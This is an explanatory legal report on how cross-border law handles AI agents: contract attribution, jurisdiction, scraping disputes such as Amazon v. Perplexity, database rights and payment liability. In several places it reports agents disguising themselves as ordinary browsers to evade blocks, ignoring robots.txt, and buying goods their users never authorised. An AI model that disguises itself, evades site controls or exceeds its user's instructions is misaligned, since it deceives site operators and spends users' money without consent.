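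Even if the order is attributed to Anna, she may not have to pay. The model law allows rules on agency, mistake and consumer protection to apply. Its optional Article 8 also prevents the seller from relying on an order if Anna could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Anna might meet the first condition if the app's instructions had not warned her that it could buy things. On the second, an order for 900 cameras might give the seller reason for suspicion, but an order for one at the normal price would not.

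The model law covers only forming and performing contracts, so it does not help with the database. It also has no rule for choosing between countries' laws, so Anna could use Article 8 only if a court first decided to apply the law of a country that had enacted the model law.

There may be no such country yet. UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview of which states have enacted its texts has no column for this model law. Mauritius legislated on the subject in May 2026, but the Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) recognised automated contracts without adding a rule that attributes a system's actions to a person. The Act also lets a natural person withdraw some typing mistakes they make when dealing with an automated system, but an error by Anna's agent would not qualify. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade (2025) also covers automated contracting,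 according to the law journal CILJ.

Later work has concentrated on contract terms. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026) records that the European Law Institute proposed working with UNCITRAL to write model terms for automated contracts. ICLRC, a research centre that observed the July session, reports in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that the Commission told its secretariat to cooperate. Such terms could supply the agreed procedure that Article 7 puts first. UNCITRAL and HCCH also scheduled a joint session for November 2026, but on platforms, payments and digital assets used as collateral, not on agents. ICLRC reports that participants in July wanted work on those subjects to exclude consumer transactions, so it may do little for buyers like Anna.

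### Where the tests fail for agents

Many of these rules depend on where the defendant lives, which nobody knows if the agent's principal is unknown. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *G v de Visser* (2012), in which a woman sued in Germany over photographs of her on a website whose owner nobody could find. The court held that the EU's jurisdiction rules could apply because the owner was probably an EU citizen and there was no firm evidence that he lived outside the EU. But if an agent has no credential, a court may have no evidence of its principal's nationality.

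The seller can still start a case in Japan, because the rule on harm there does not depend on who the defendant is. But the seller has nobody to send the court papers to. In *CLM v CLN* (2022), Singapore's High Court granted orders against unnamed people who had stolen cryptocurrency. The victim could trace the stolen coins to exchanges, which could freeze them and help to identify the thieves, whereas a corrupted database leaves nothing similar to freeze.

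The place of the damage can also be unclear. The seller's database was in Japan, but suppose the seller had stored it with a cloud provider that kept copies in Tokyo and Dublin. The damage might count as happening at either server or at the seller's office. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), which concerned a company's reputation online, the Court of Justice let the company sue for all its loss where its main interests lay. In *Universal Music* (2016), the court held that the location of a bank account is not enough on its own to give a court jurisdiction over financial loss. Neither case settles where damage to data occurs. The seller's place of business seems the better choice because the seller may not know where the copies are, and the provider can move them at any time.

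An agent may also accept terms that specify which court will decide disputes. This is mostly a problem for businesses, because Brussels Ia largely disregards clauses that require a consumer to sue or defend abroad if she agreed to them before the dispute arose. Between businesses, the Court of Justice held in *El Majdoub* (2015) that ticking a box can create a valid agreement on the court, provided that the buyer can save and print the terms. That case involved a human buyer. When an agent ticks the box, a court has to decide whether the agent's permission to buy includes permission to agree to a foreign court.

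If a German company's purchasing agent accepts a clause that gives Singapore's courts exclusive jurisdiction, the 2005 Hague Convention could make a Singapore judgment enforceable against the company throughout the EU. The company can reduce this risk by limiting its agent to approved clauses, but a shop that cannot see the limit may argue that it reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

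### Agents that work out the applicable law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes that agents work out which law applies before they act. An agent could use location data, contract terms, regularly updated databases of each country's law, and instructions from its deployer about which country's rules to follow. Developers would also need to test how accurately the agent identifies the applicable law.

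This seems most useful for contracts. Before ordering the camera, Anna's agent could find out where the shop is, whether it advertises delivery to Germany and which country's law its terms specify. It could then warn her that she might lose her right to cancel, and she could choose a German shop instead.

When an agent causes damage, the applicable law can depend on which court later hears the case. A court in Tokyo could apply Japanese law to a faulty message, a court in Singapore could apply Japanese and Singapore law together to the same message, and a German court might apply German law. Before sending the message, the agent would have to predict where someone might sue, or follow the strictest rule among all the countries that might be involved, which it cannot do if two countries' laws truly conflict. It may also lack facts it needs, such as where a shop stores its data or where other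 people who might be harmed live.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction counts. A deployer that makes this decision has an interest in choosing lenient rules. Its choice would not bind a court, although a record of its checks could help show that it had taken care. Testing an agent's answers about jurisdiction is difficult where the rules are unclear and lawyers disagree. A tester can mark an answer right or wrong for a consumer buying from a shop that plainly targets her country, but there is no agreed answer for a database with copies in two countries.

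## Agents that browse and copy websites in other countries

Anna's agent copied 40,000 pages from the French price-comparison site, whose operator has no contract with her and no repair bill to show a court. What the operator can do depends partly on whether it can detect agents in order to refuse them, and partly on whether the law backs up its refusal.

### What a site sees

When software requests a web page, the site receives the sending machine's network address, any cookies from earlier visits and a line of text that names the software (the user-agent string). The name can be false, so a bot can pass as an ordinary browser such as Chrome.

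The other clues depend on where the agent runs. An agent on a company's server sends its requests from a data centre, and the site can look up who holds the IP address. If the agent runs inside the user's own browser, the requests come from her home connection with her cookies, and she may already be logged in. The site might detect unusually fast clicking, but otherwise the visit looks like a customer's.

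A website's owner can ask agents to stay away using robots.txt, a text file listing which bots may fetch which pages. In August 2025 Amazon changed its file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Compliance is voluntary, and the internet standard for these files states that they do not control access. Some agent operators argue that robots.txt applies only to crawlers that collect pages in bulk, not when a person has asked for a particular page. Owners can also forbid agents in their terms of service, but a contract binds only people who have accepted it. They can block suspicious addresses or require visitors to solve puzzles, but this may turn away human customers.

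Signed requests let sites recognise agents more reliably. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, each signed request includes the web address where the agent's operator has published its public key, so any site can check the signature. This works across borders without an agreement between governments, but it identifies only whoever controls the web address, not the user. Signing also makes an agent easy to block, so operators whose agents are unwelcome have little reason to sign.

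An agent that poses as an ordinary browser is harder for a site to refuse and harder to trace to the company behind it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI company Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler that posed as Chrome on a Mac and changed addresses to get round blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted another company's traffic as Perplexity's and had confused users' requests with crawling. Signatures would have made part of that dispute easy to settle. If Anna's agent ran in her browser under Chrome's name, the French site's log would show her address but not the Singapore company.

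### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on whether a site can keep agents out is Amazon's US lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon first complained to Perplexity in November 2024 about a feature that bought goods through Amazon accounts run by Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity agreed to stop and then broke the agreement. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant.

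The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the opinion of the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how the Assistant shops:

1. The user asks it to find an item on Amazon.
2. It takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on her computer carries them out and exchanges data with Amazon.

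Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon's first successful block. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent's activity and breaching Amazon's Conditions of Use. Days later Amazon sued, alleging "trespass" with "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying.

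Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed, because users had let Perplexity into their accounts but Amazon had not. The staff time Amazon spent detecting and blocking Comet met the $5,000 threshold. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and told the company to destroy the data they had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because she allowed seven days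 for an appeal and the Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On appeal, the parties disagreed about who is acting when an agent clicks. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a buyer's address and card details without Apple being considered a visitor to the shop. It argued that its computers never contacted Amazon's and that software has no intention beyond the user's instructions. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers decide what the Assistant does next. It cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop.

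On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool. They decided that the user, not Perplexity, had used it to access Amazon's computers, because only her browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but that was not enough. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed access and discussed only permission.

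The judges also relied on a rule that courts should interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's customers could be accomplices to a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. For example, it argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, but the judges found this too abstract.

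The holding covers only two statutes, one product and the evidence at an early stage of the case, so it does not establish that agents may go wherever their users may go. The court left open whether a company with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing a site, and whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that the outcome depended on the agent's design, and that an agent whose own servers contact a site may be treated differently. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* gives similar advice. Anna's shopping agent runs on a server rented by the Singapore company, so the company could not count on the ruling if an American shop sued it.

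The disguise did not affect the result, although the court placed it at the centre of the dispute. Once the user is the one who enters, these statutes apply the same way whether or not Perplexity hid the agent. A site therefore cannot use them to make this kind of agent identify itself, and would need a contract or a new law.

Supporters of the ruling include EFF, a digital-rights group whose brief the court quoted, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* welcomes the protection it gives journalists and researchers who study platforms with automated tools. McCarthy (2026), a critic of the earlier injunction, calls the opinion a better precedent than the one it replaced in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds.

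Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, asks what the decision means for users. If the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, Amazon could in principle sue her. A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer looks weak, since Amazon gave her the account and she views only pages open to her. A contract claim looks stronger, because she accepted terms that forbid unauthorised agents, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms. Goldman sees a problem either way, because strict enforcement would make people check for permission before visiting each site with an agent, and ignoring the terms would leave sites unable to refuse agents they clearly do not want.

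Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The holding depends on which computers communicate with which, so a false account of the servers could undermine it.

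A day earlier Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a message that unauthorised agents breach its Conditions of Use. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had earlier said that Muse cannot see passwords.

A website owner can win a contract claim even after losing a ruling under the CFAA. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the data company hiQ, holding that copying public LinkedIn pages was not access without authorisation. Ropes & Gray point out that a lower court then found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

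Congress could change the rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Mark Warner has introduced an AI AGENT Act that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents.

### Whose permission counts elsewhere

Other countries' laws answer the question that the Ninth Circuit avoided, namely whether a user's permission is enough when the site objects.

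In Japan, a user's consent is largely enough for an agent to log in to their account. The 1999 law against unauthorised computer access punishes people for using someone else's password unless the site's operator or the password's rightful holder approves. An agent that logs in to a Japanese shop with a customer's password and consent therefore does not break this law, even if the agent's servers contact the shop directly.

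Chinese courts have been stricter. In *Weibo v. Maimai* (2016), a networking app had taken data about users of Weibo, a social network. A Beijing court held that such an app needs the user's consent to share data with the platform, the platform's consent to pass it on, and the user's consent again for the new use. Under that test, Anna's approval would give her agent only part of the consent it needed.

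Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has explicitly forbidden businesses to use improper means, such as fraud or getting round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The law also covers conduct abroad that harms businesses or consumers in China, so it could apply to a Singapore company's agent.

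The rule matters for phone agents. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant reads the screen and taps buttons in other companies' apps, using permissions that the phone's operating system does not give ordinary apps. Users soon reported that WeChat had logged them out, and shopping and payment apps also obstructed the assistant. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said its existing security measures had been triggered and that it had done nothing special.

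Like Comet, the Doubao assistant works on the user's device and in the user's account. That design protected Perplexity in California, but it would not settle a dispute in China, because the unfair-competition rule there does not depend on who entered the computer. A court would look at how the assistant dealt with WeChat's protections and how it affected ByteDance, Tencent and their users. ByteDance could argue that the user owns the phone and the account, and is entitled to help with her own messages. Tencent could answer that the activity of software able to tap any button is hard to distinguish from fraud.

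European rules vary by country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that a travel portal did not compete unfairly by automatically collecting an airline's fares against the airline's terms, since ticking a box to accept terms is not a technical barrier. French criminal law punishes fraudulently entering or remaining in a computer system. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a health agency's documents through a Google search and kept downloading them after he saw a login page and realised they were not meant to be public. An agent may reach such a page and continue without its user knowing, and a court would then have to decide whether the user or the deployer had the necessary intent.

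### Rules on copying

Lawful access to a site does not necessarily include the right to keep copies. Copyright does not protect facts such as prices, though it may protect the photos and reviews around them. The EU also gives a database right to anyone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part, and from repeatedly taking small parts in a way that harms the owner's business. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) the Court of Justice added that the owner can do this only if the copying threatens its chance of recovering its investment.

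A comparison site that collects prices from many shops may well qualify for the EU database right. French courts upheld this right for the classified-ads site Leboncoin against a rival that had copied its property listings. Whether Anna's agent took a substantial part depends on the site's size, since 40,000 pages might be most of the database or a fiftieth of it. The right belongs only to people and companies from the EU, so the Japanese seller could not claim it even if someone copied its whole catalogue in Germany.

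A 2019 directive permits copying for text and data mining, defined as automated analysis that produces information such as trends or patterns. Comparing prices may well qualify. The exception also covers the database right, but owners can opt out, and the opt-out for online content must be machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg found that a ban written in ordinary language in a photo agency's terms did not meet that standard, at least for copying done in 2021. The argument that such terms are not machine-readable weakens as AI models get better at reading them. A French site can avoid the dispute by putting its opt-out in robots.txt, a file that is not binding in itself but has legal effect when used this way.

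Japan's exception is broader. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve anyone enjoying the work, and gives copyright owners no general right to opt out. It does not cover copying that unreasonably harms the owner. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 guidance gives the example of bypassing a site's blocks to copy a database that the owner plans to sell for analysis.

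The purpose of a copy therefore matters a great deal in Japan. An agent that copies a review to extract the camera's price is analysing data, but one that reproduces the review for Anna to read lets her enjoy it. The Japanese newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over copied articles. Yomiuri counted about 120,000 of them, and the other two alleged that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files.

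China again relies on competition law. Baidu copied restaurant reviews from the site Dianping into its own map service, and lost the resulting case on appeal in 2017. The judges found this use unfair because users could read the reviews without visiting Dianping, even though Baidu's crawler had obeyed Dianping's robots.txt. They ordered Baidu to pay 3 million yuan in damages.

If the copied pages contain people's names, data protection law also applies. Under the GDPR, a company that copies a reviewer's name, even from a published review, needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the reviewer's interests. In 2024 the French regulator fined the company KASPR €240,000 for collecting LinkedIn users' contact details, including some that users had chosen to hide.

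### One request under two laws

Suppose the shopping agent runs on a server in Singapore and the French site's robots.txt file disallows bots. The agent ignores the file and stores the 40,000 pages.

1. *The visit.* The pages are public, so the agent needs no password. Ignoring robots.txt is not an offence in itself in either country.
2. *The copy in Singapore.* Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for computational data analysis, and contract terms cannot take this away. Singapore also has no separate database right. The copy is probably lawful, as long as the company does not pass the pages on to Anna.
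3. *The same copy in France.* The opt-out removes the text-and-data-mining exception. If the pages are a substantial part of the database and taking them threatens the site's investment, the copying infringes its database right.
4. *The reviewers' names.* Singapore's data protection law allows companies to collect publicly available personal data without consent. The GDPR would require a legal basis.

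The database claim depends on where the copying happened, because French database law covers only acts in France. The directive defines extraction as transferring contents to another medium. The company can argue that the medium is its server in Singapore, and the site can argue that the transfer started from its server in France. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), the Court of Justice dealt only with the other protected act, making the contents available to the public, and held that this can take place in the country whose public the sender targets. The French site may therefore have a better claim in Germany, where the company has customers. A few camera prices for Anna would not be enough, because the service must give customers there access to a substantial part of the database.

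The GDPR covers foreign companies when they process data in connection with offering services to people in the EU, wherever the server is. That includes Anna's data, but it is less clear that it includes the French reviewers' data, because the company was not offering them anything.

Where copying happens can decide a case before a court reaches the merits. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London for copying its photos to train a model, but dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

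EU legislators tried to close this gap for developers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires these developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to its preamble, a developer that puts a model on the EU market has this duty wherever the copying for training takes place. The American developer would have to comply, but the Singapore company would not, because it only uses the model.

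## Agents that pay across borders

Copying the French site's pages involved no payment, but to buy the camera, Anna's agent had to send €900 from a German card to a shop in Japan. Card payments already cross borders routinely, through banks and card networks whose contracts with each other settle many disputes before they reach court.

### Who checks the €900 payment

Suppose Anna saved her credit card with the Singapore company when she signed up. The payment then goes through six steps:

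1. *Saving the card.* Anna's German bank asks her to confirm in its app that she wants to save the card. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for payments the Singapore company starts.
2. *Checkout.* The agent sends the shop the order, a delivery address and the token.
3. *The seller's bank.* This bank, called the acquirer, passes the request to the network. It checked who the shop was when it took the shop on, but it knows nothing about Anna.
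4. *The network.* It checks that the token is valid and forwards the request to Anna's bank, called the issuer.
5. *The issuer.* It checks the card and the credit limit, compares the payment with Anna's usual spending, and decides whether to ask her to confirm.
6. *Settlement.* If the issuer approves, the shop ships the camera. A day or more later the network collects the money from the issuer and pays the acquirer, which pays the shop in yen.

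Nobody in this chain checks whether Anna told her agent to buy anything. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The issuer's fraud checks are a weak substitute because banks designed them around human habits. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, suggests that banks also examine the user's original instruction and the agent's identity token.

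EU law has a stronger check at step 5. Strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs that the payer is present, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments the approval must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. If the bank asked Anna to confirm, her phone would show the shop and the price, and she could refuse. Banks may skip the check for online payments up to €30, and up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough, but neither exemption covers a €900 payment. However, the acquirer is in Japan, and European regulators expect only an issuer's best effort when a foreign shop's system does not support the check.

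An agent's operator might try to avoid the confirmation by labelling the payment "merchant-initiated", the category for charges such as monthly gym fees. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that this would fail under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. The legal test is who triggers the payment, and a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered it herself. The customer must also have given her mandate to the merchant, but an agent's user normally gives it to the agent. Anna could still set up a standing mandate with one shop, but that is little use to an agent that searches for new shops.

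### What counts as unauthorised in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) covers the German bank's part of the transaction even though the seller's bank is in Japan. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and all of it if she was grossly negligent or committed fraud. If the bank did not require strong authentication, she pays nothing unless she committed fraud. If the payment is authorised, the bank generally owes her no refund, and she has to pursue the shop or the Singapore company.

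Under the directive, a payment is authorised if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The €900 payment can be read in two ways under that definition.

On the first reading, the payment is unauthorised because Anna consented to a search for prices, not to a purchase. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her card details is not necessarily enough. If the bank never asked her to confirm, it must refund the full €900.

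On the second reading, the payment is authorised because Anna gave the Singapore company a token that could be used to pay shops, and her bank treats payments made with that token as hers. The bank could not see her instructions to the agent, and any dispute over them is between her and the company. Similarly, if she lent a friend her card to buy bread and the friend bought a television, her dispute would be with the friend.

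The first reading is stronger for Anna, who never asked for a purchase. It is weaker for a user who lets the agent spend up to €500 and finds that it has spent €900, because she did agree that the agent could pay with her card and only the amount exceeded what she allowed. If the agent stays within the budget but buys a bad camera, the payment is clearly authorised and the complaint is about the agent's quality. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the change from a one-off instruction to an ongoing mandate, which a system has to interpret.

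Each reading also creates a practical problem. If banks had to refund every purchase that went beyond a user's instructions, they would be covering losses caused by software they neither chose nor control, and many would decline agents' payments or demand a confirmation each time. If users had to bear the loss, recovering it would require a claim against a deployer that may be in another country.

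Freshfields found no guidance on an agent that exceeds a spending limit, and suggested that regulators might draw an analogy with push-payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. British rules make the sending and receiving banks split the refund in such cases, but only for transfers within Britain, so they offer no model for a foreign seller's bank. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

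### What the new EU regulation changes

The Payment Services Regulation will replace most of the directive's rules on payments and apply directly in every member state. The member states' governments adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but the European Parliament still has to vote. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so probably not before late 2028.

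The Council of the EU's April compromise text (2026) keeps the immediate refund and the €50 limit. A bank that has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence gets up to 15 business days to investigate, and must then either refund the money or give the customer its reasons and evidence. Before accusing the customer of either, it must invite them to explain what happened. Anna could use that stage to show her chat with the agent. A recorded strong authentication will not necessarily prove by itself that she authorised the payment, which matters if an agent completes the check for her.

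In the regulation's preamble, the drafters acknowledge that new kinds of fraud blur the line between authorised and unauthorised payments, and that refunds can no longer be limited to unauthorised ones. With deception by criminals in mind, they extended refunds to customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, and to transfers that go wrong because the bank failed to check the recipient's name properly. They rejected a general right to refunds as too expensive and likely to make customers careless. Neither extension covers an honest agent that misunderstands its user, so Anna's case depends on the meaning of consent.

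It would help her settle the dispute out of court. Few people would sue over €900 without knowing which reading a judge would prefer. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, Parliament's negotiators insisted that banks and other payment companies take part in out-of-court dispute resolution whenever a consumer chooses it.

### The same payment from New York

If Anna lived in New York, her rights would depend on which kind of card she had saved. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. Anna gave no actual authority to buy. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or its credentials to, until she tells the bank that this person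 is no longer authorised. The official commentary adds that a consumer is fully liable when someone she gave the card to exceeds the authority she granted.

How a court classifies the agent makes little difference. If the software is Anna's tool, she started the transfer herself, and if the Singapore company started it, she had given the company her card. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a retail bank trade group, accepts that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The association has an interest in this reading because banks would otherwise bear many of those losses, but the commentary supports it.

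Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) discusses whether a debit card counts as stolen if an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. It adds that a consumer would have to show that she received no benefit, which is hard if she has a new camera that the agent bought.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The federal appeals court for New York applied this test in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). An airline had let a pilot buy fuel with its card for some flights, and he charged about $89,000 for others. The court held that the pilot had apparent authority, so the airline had to pay. Anna's bank would compare her agent to the pilot. She could answer that her agent, unlike the pilot, had permission only to look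 and not to buy.

Credit-card holders also have rights that do not depend on the agent's authority. Anna could dispute a charge for goods she did not accept if she wrote to the bank within 60 days of the bill, so refusing the parcel might help her. She could also withhold payment over a disagreement with a shop, but normally only for a purchase in her home state or within 100 miles of her home. A purchase from a shop in Tokyo falls outside that range unless a court decides that an online purchase takes place where the buyer is.

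An enforcement attorney from New York argued at the conference PYMNTS covered that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Both regulations divide losses between consumers and banks, and neither assigns any to the company that built the agent.

### How card networks move the loss abroad

If Anna's German bank refunds her, it can try to recover the money from Japan without going to court by filing a dispute, known as a chargeback, under the network's rules. The network takes €900 from what it owes the seller's bank and credits Anna's bank, and the seller's bank charges the shop. The shop can contest the claim, for example with proof that it delivered the camera to Anna's address. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

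This works across borders because both banks have contracts with the same network, which handles their money every day. The network can enforce its decision by adjusting the next settlement, so nobody has to ask a Japanese court to recognise a German claim. Merchants fund the arrangement through the fees they pay to accept cards, as the Consumer Bankers Association explains.

The result may still be unfair. Card networks sort disputes into categories such as fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that differ from their description. A purchase that the user's own agent made by mistake fits none of these neatly. If the issuer files it as fraud, the shop may lose €900 and have to get the camera back from Germany, although it shipped exactly what the agent ordered. If the shop used 3-D Secure, the networks' system for having the issuer authenticate an online buyer, the issuer normally bears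 the fraud loss instead. In both cases the Singapore company pays nothing, although it is best placed to stop its agent from buying things. It can be charged back only if it has signed a contract that binds it to the network's rules.

The networks' zero-liability promises to cardholders go further than US law requires, but they cover unauthorised use, so they also depend on the disputed meaning of "unauthorised". American Express avoids this problem by committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. That article, a press release from a company that sells chargeback services, also cites a forecast of 324 million chargebacks a year by 2028, before counting any effect of agents.

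### What the agent payment protocols add

Several companies have published ways for an agent to prove more at checkout than that it has a card token. These methods differ in what the agent presents as proof.

| Scheme | What the agent presents | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed requests to the shop | That the visitor is an agent Visa has approved, not an anonymous bot |
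| Mastercard Agent Pay | A token issued for a particular agent, with a record of the user's intent | Which agent paid, and what the user had allowed |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Mandates that the user has signed | That the user approved this basket, or set rules in advance that cover it |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token limited to one shop and a maximum amount | That the charge stays within what the user confirmed in the chat |
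| x402 | A signed transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar | That the money has arrived |

*Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are already processing agents' payments. The card-based schemes keep the chargeback system and improve the evidence available in disputes. A shop that required an AP2 mandate would also have refused the camera order, because Anna had not signed one for a purchase.

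Signed limits could also affect whether the law treats an overspending agent's payment as authorised. The argument that the payment is still authorised relies on the bank being unable to see the user's instructions, and a bank that receives a mandate for €500 and approves €900 can't make that argument. The deployer's terms may still treat any payment as the user's own, and the parties could still dispute what a mandate in ordinary words, such as "a good camera for travelling", allows.

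Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks. With x402, a server answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a transfer, and the server delivers once the payment goes through. Neither side needs a bank that operates in the other's country. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that American consumer-protection law may not cover some or all crypto payments. An agent looking for the lowest fee might choose this route without its user noticing the protections she had given up.

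The amounts are still small. Griffin and colleagues cite about 3.1 million x402 payments worth $1.2 million on one blockchain, Base, in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, an average of 39 cents. The protocol's own dashboard and the analysis firm Chainalysis use a wider definition and count more than 72 million payments worth about $24 million over a similar period. On either count, agents mostly use x402 to buy things like data rather than goods like cameras.

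### A mandate that a foreign bank can check

The working paper by Griffin and colleagues comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the company codes of that name. More than 3.4 million legal entities have one. The paper proposes an "agent mandate credential", which would let a bank in any country check both the company behind an agent and the agent's authority to pay. It uses the example of a finance chief who wants an agent to move spare cash between currencies:

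1. An approved issuer gives the company a signed digital version of its code.
2. The finance chief receives a credential proving her official role in that company.
3. She issues a mandate credential to the agent. It states what kinds of payment the agent may make, the maximum amount, the permitted recipients and the expiry date. The agent's own cryptographic identifier is created under hers, which ties the two together from the start.
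4. The agent sends its payment instruction to the payment provider with the whole chain of credentials.
5. The provider checks each link, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with its limits.
6. The provider pays using its own access to the payment system, so the agent never holds the account credentials. Every action leaves a signed record.

Unlike the chain in *AgentCap*, GLEIF's begins with a registered company and a named officer, which a foreign bank can recognise. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), expects cross-border payments to benefit first because one transaction involves several jurisdictions and rulebooks. GLEIF would gain from wider use of its codes, and the working paper does not state GLEIF's official position.

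Much of the design is unfinished. The paper does not specify the credential's exact fields or whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking a credential. A mandate also cannot contain facts that change after it is issued, such as a new name on a sanctions list or how much of a limit the agent has already spent. Someone has to check those at the time of payment. The paper lists five candidates, including the buyer's bank, the payment network and the company itself, but does not choose one.

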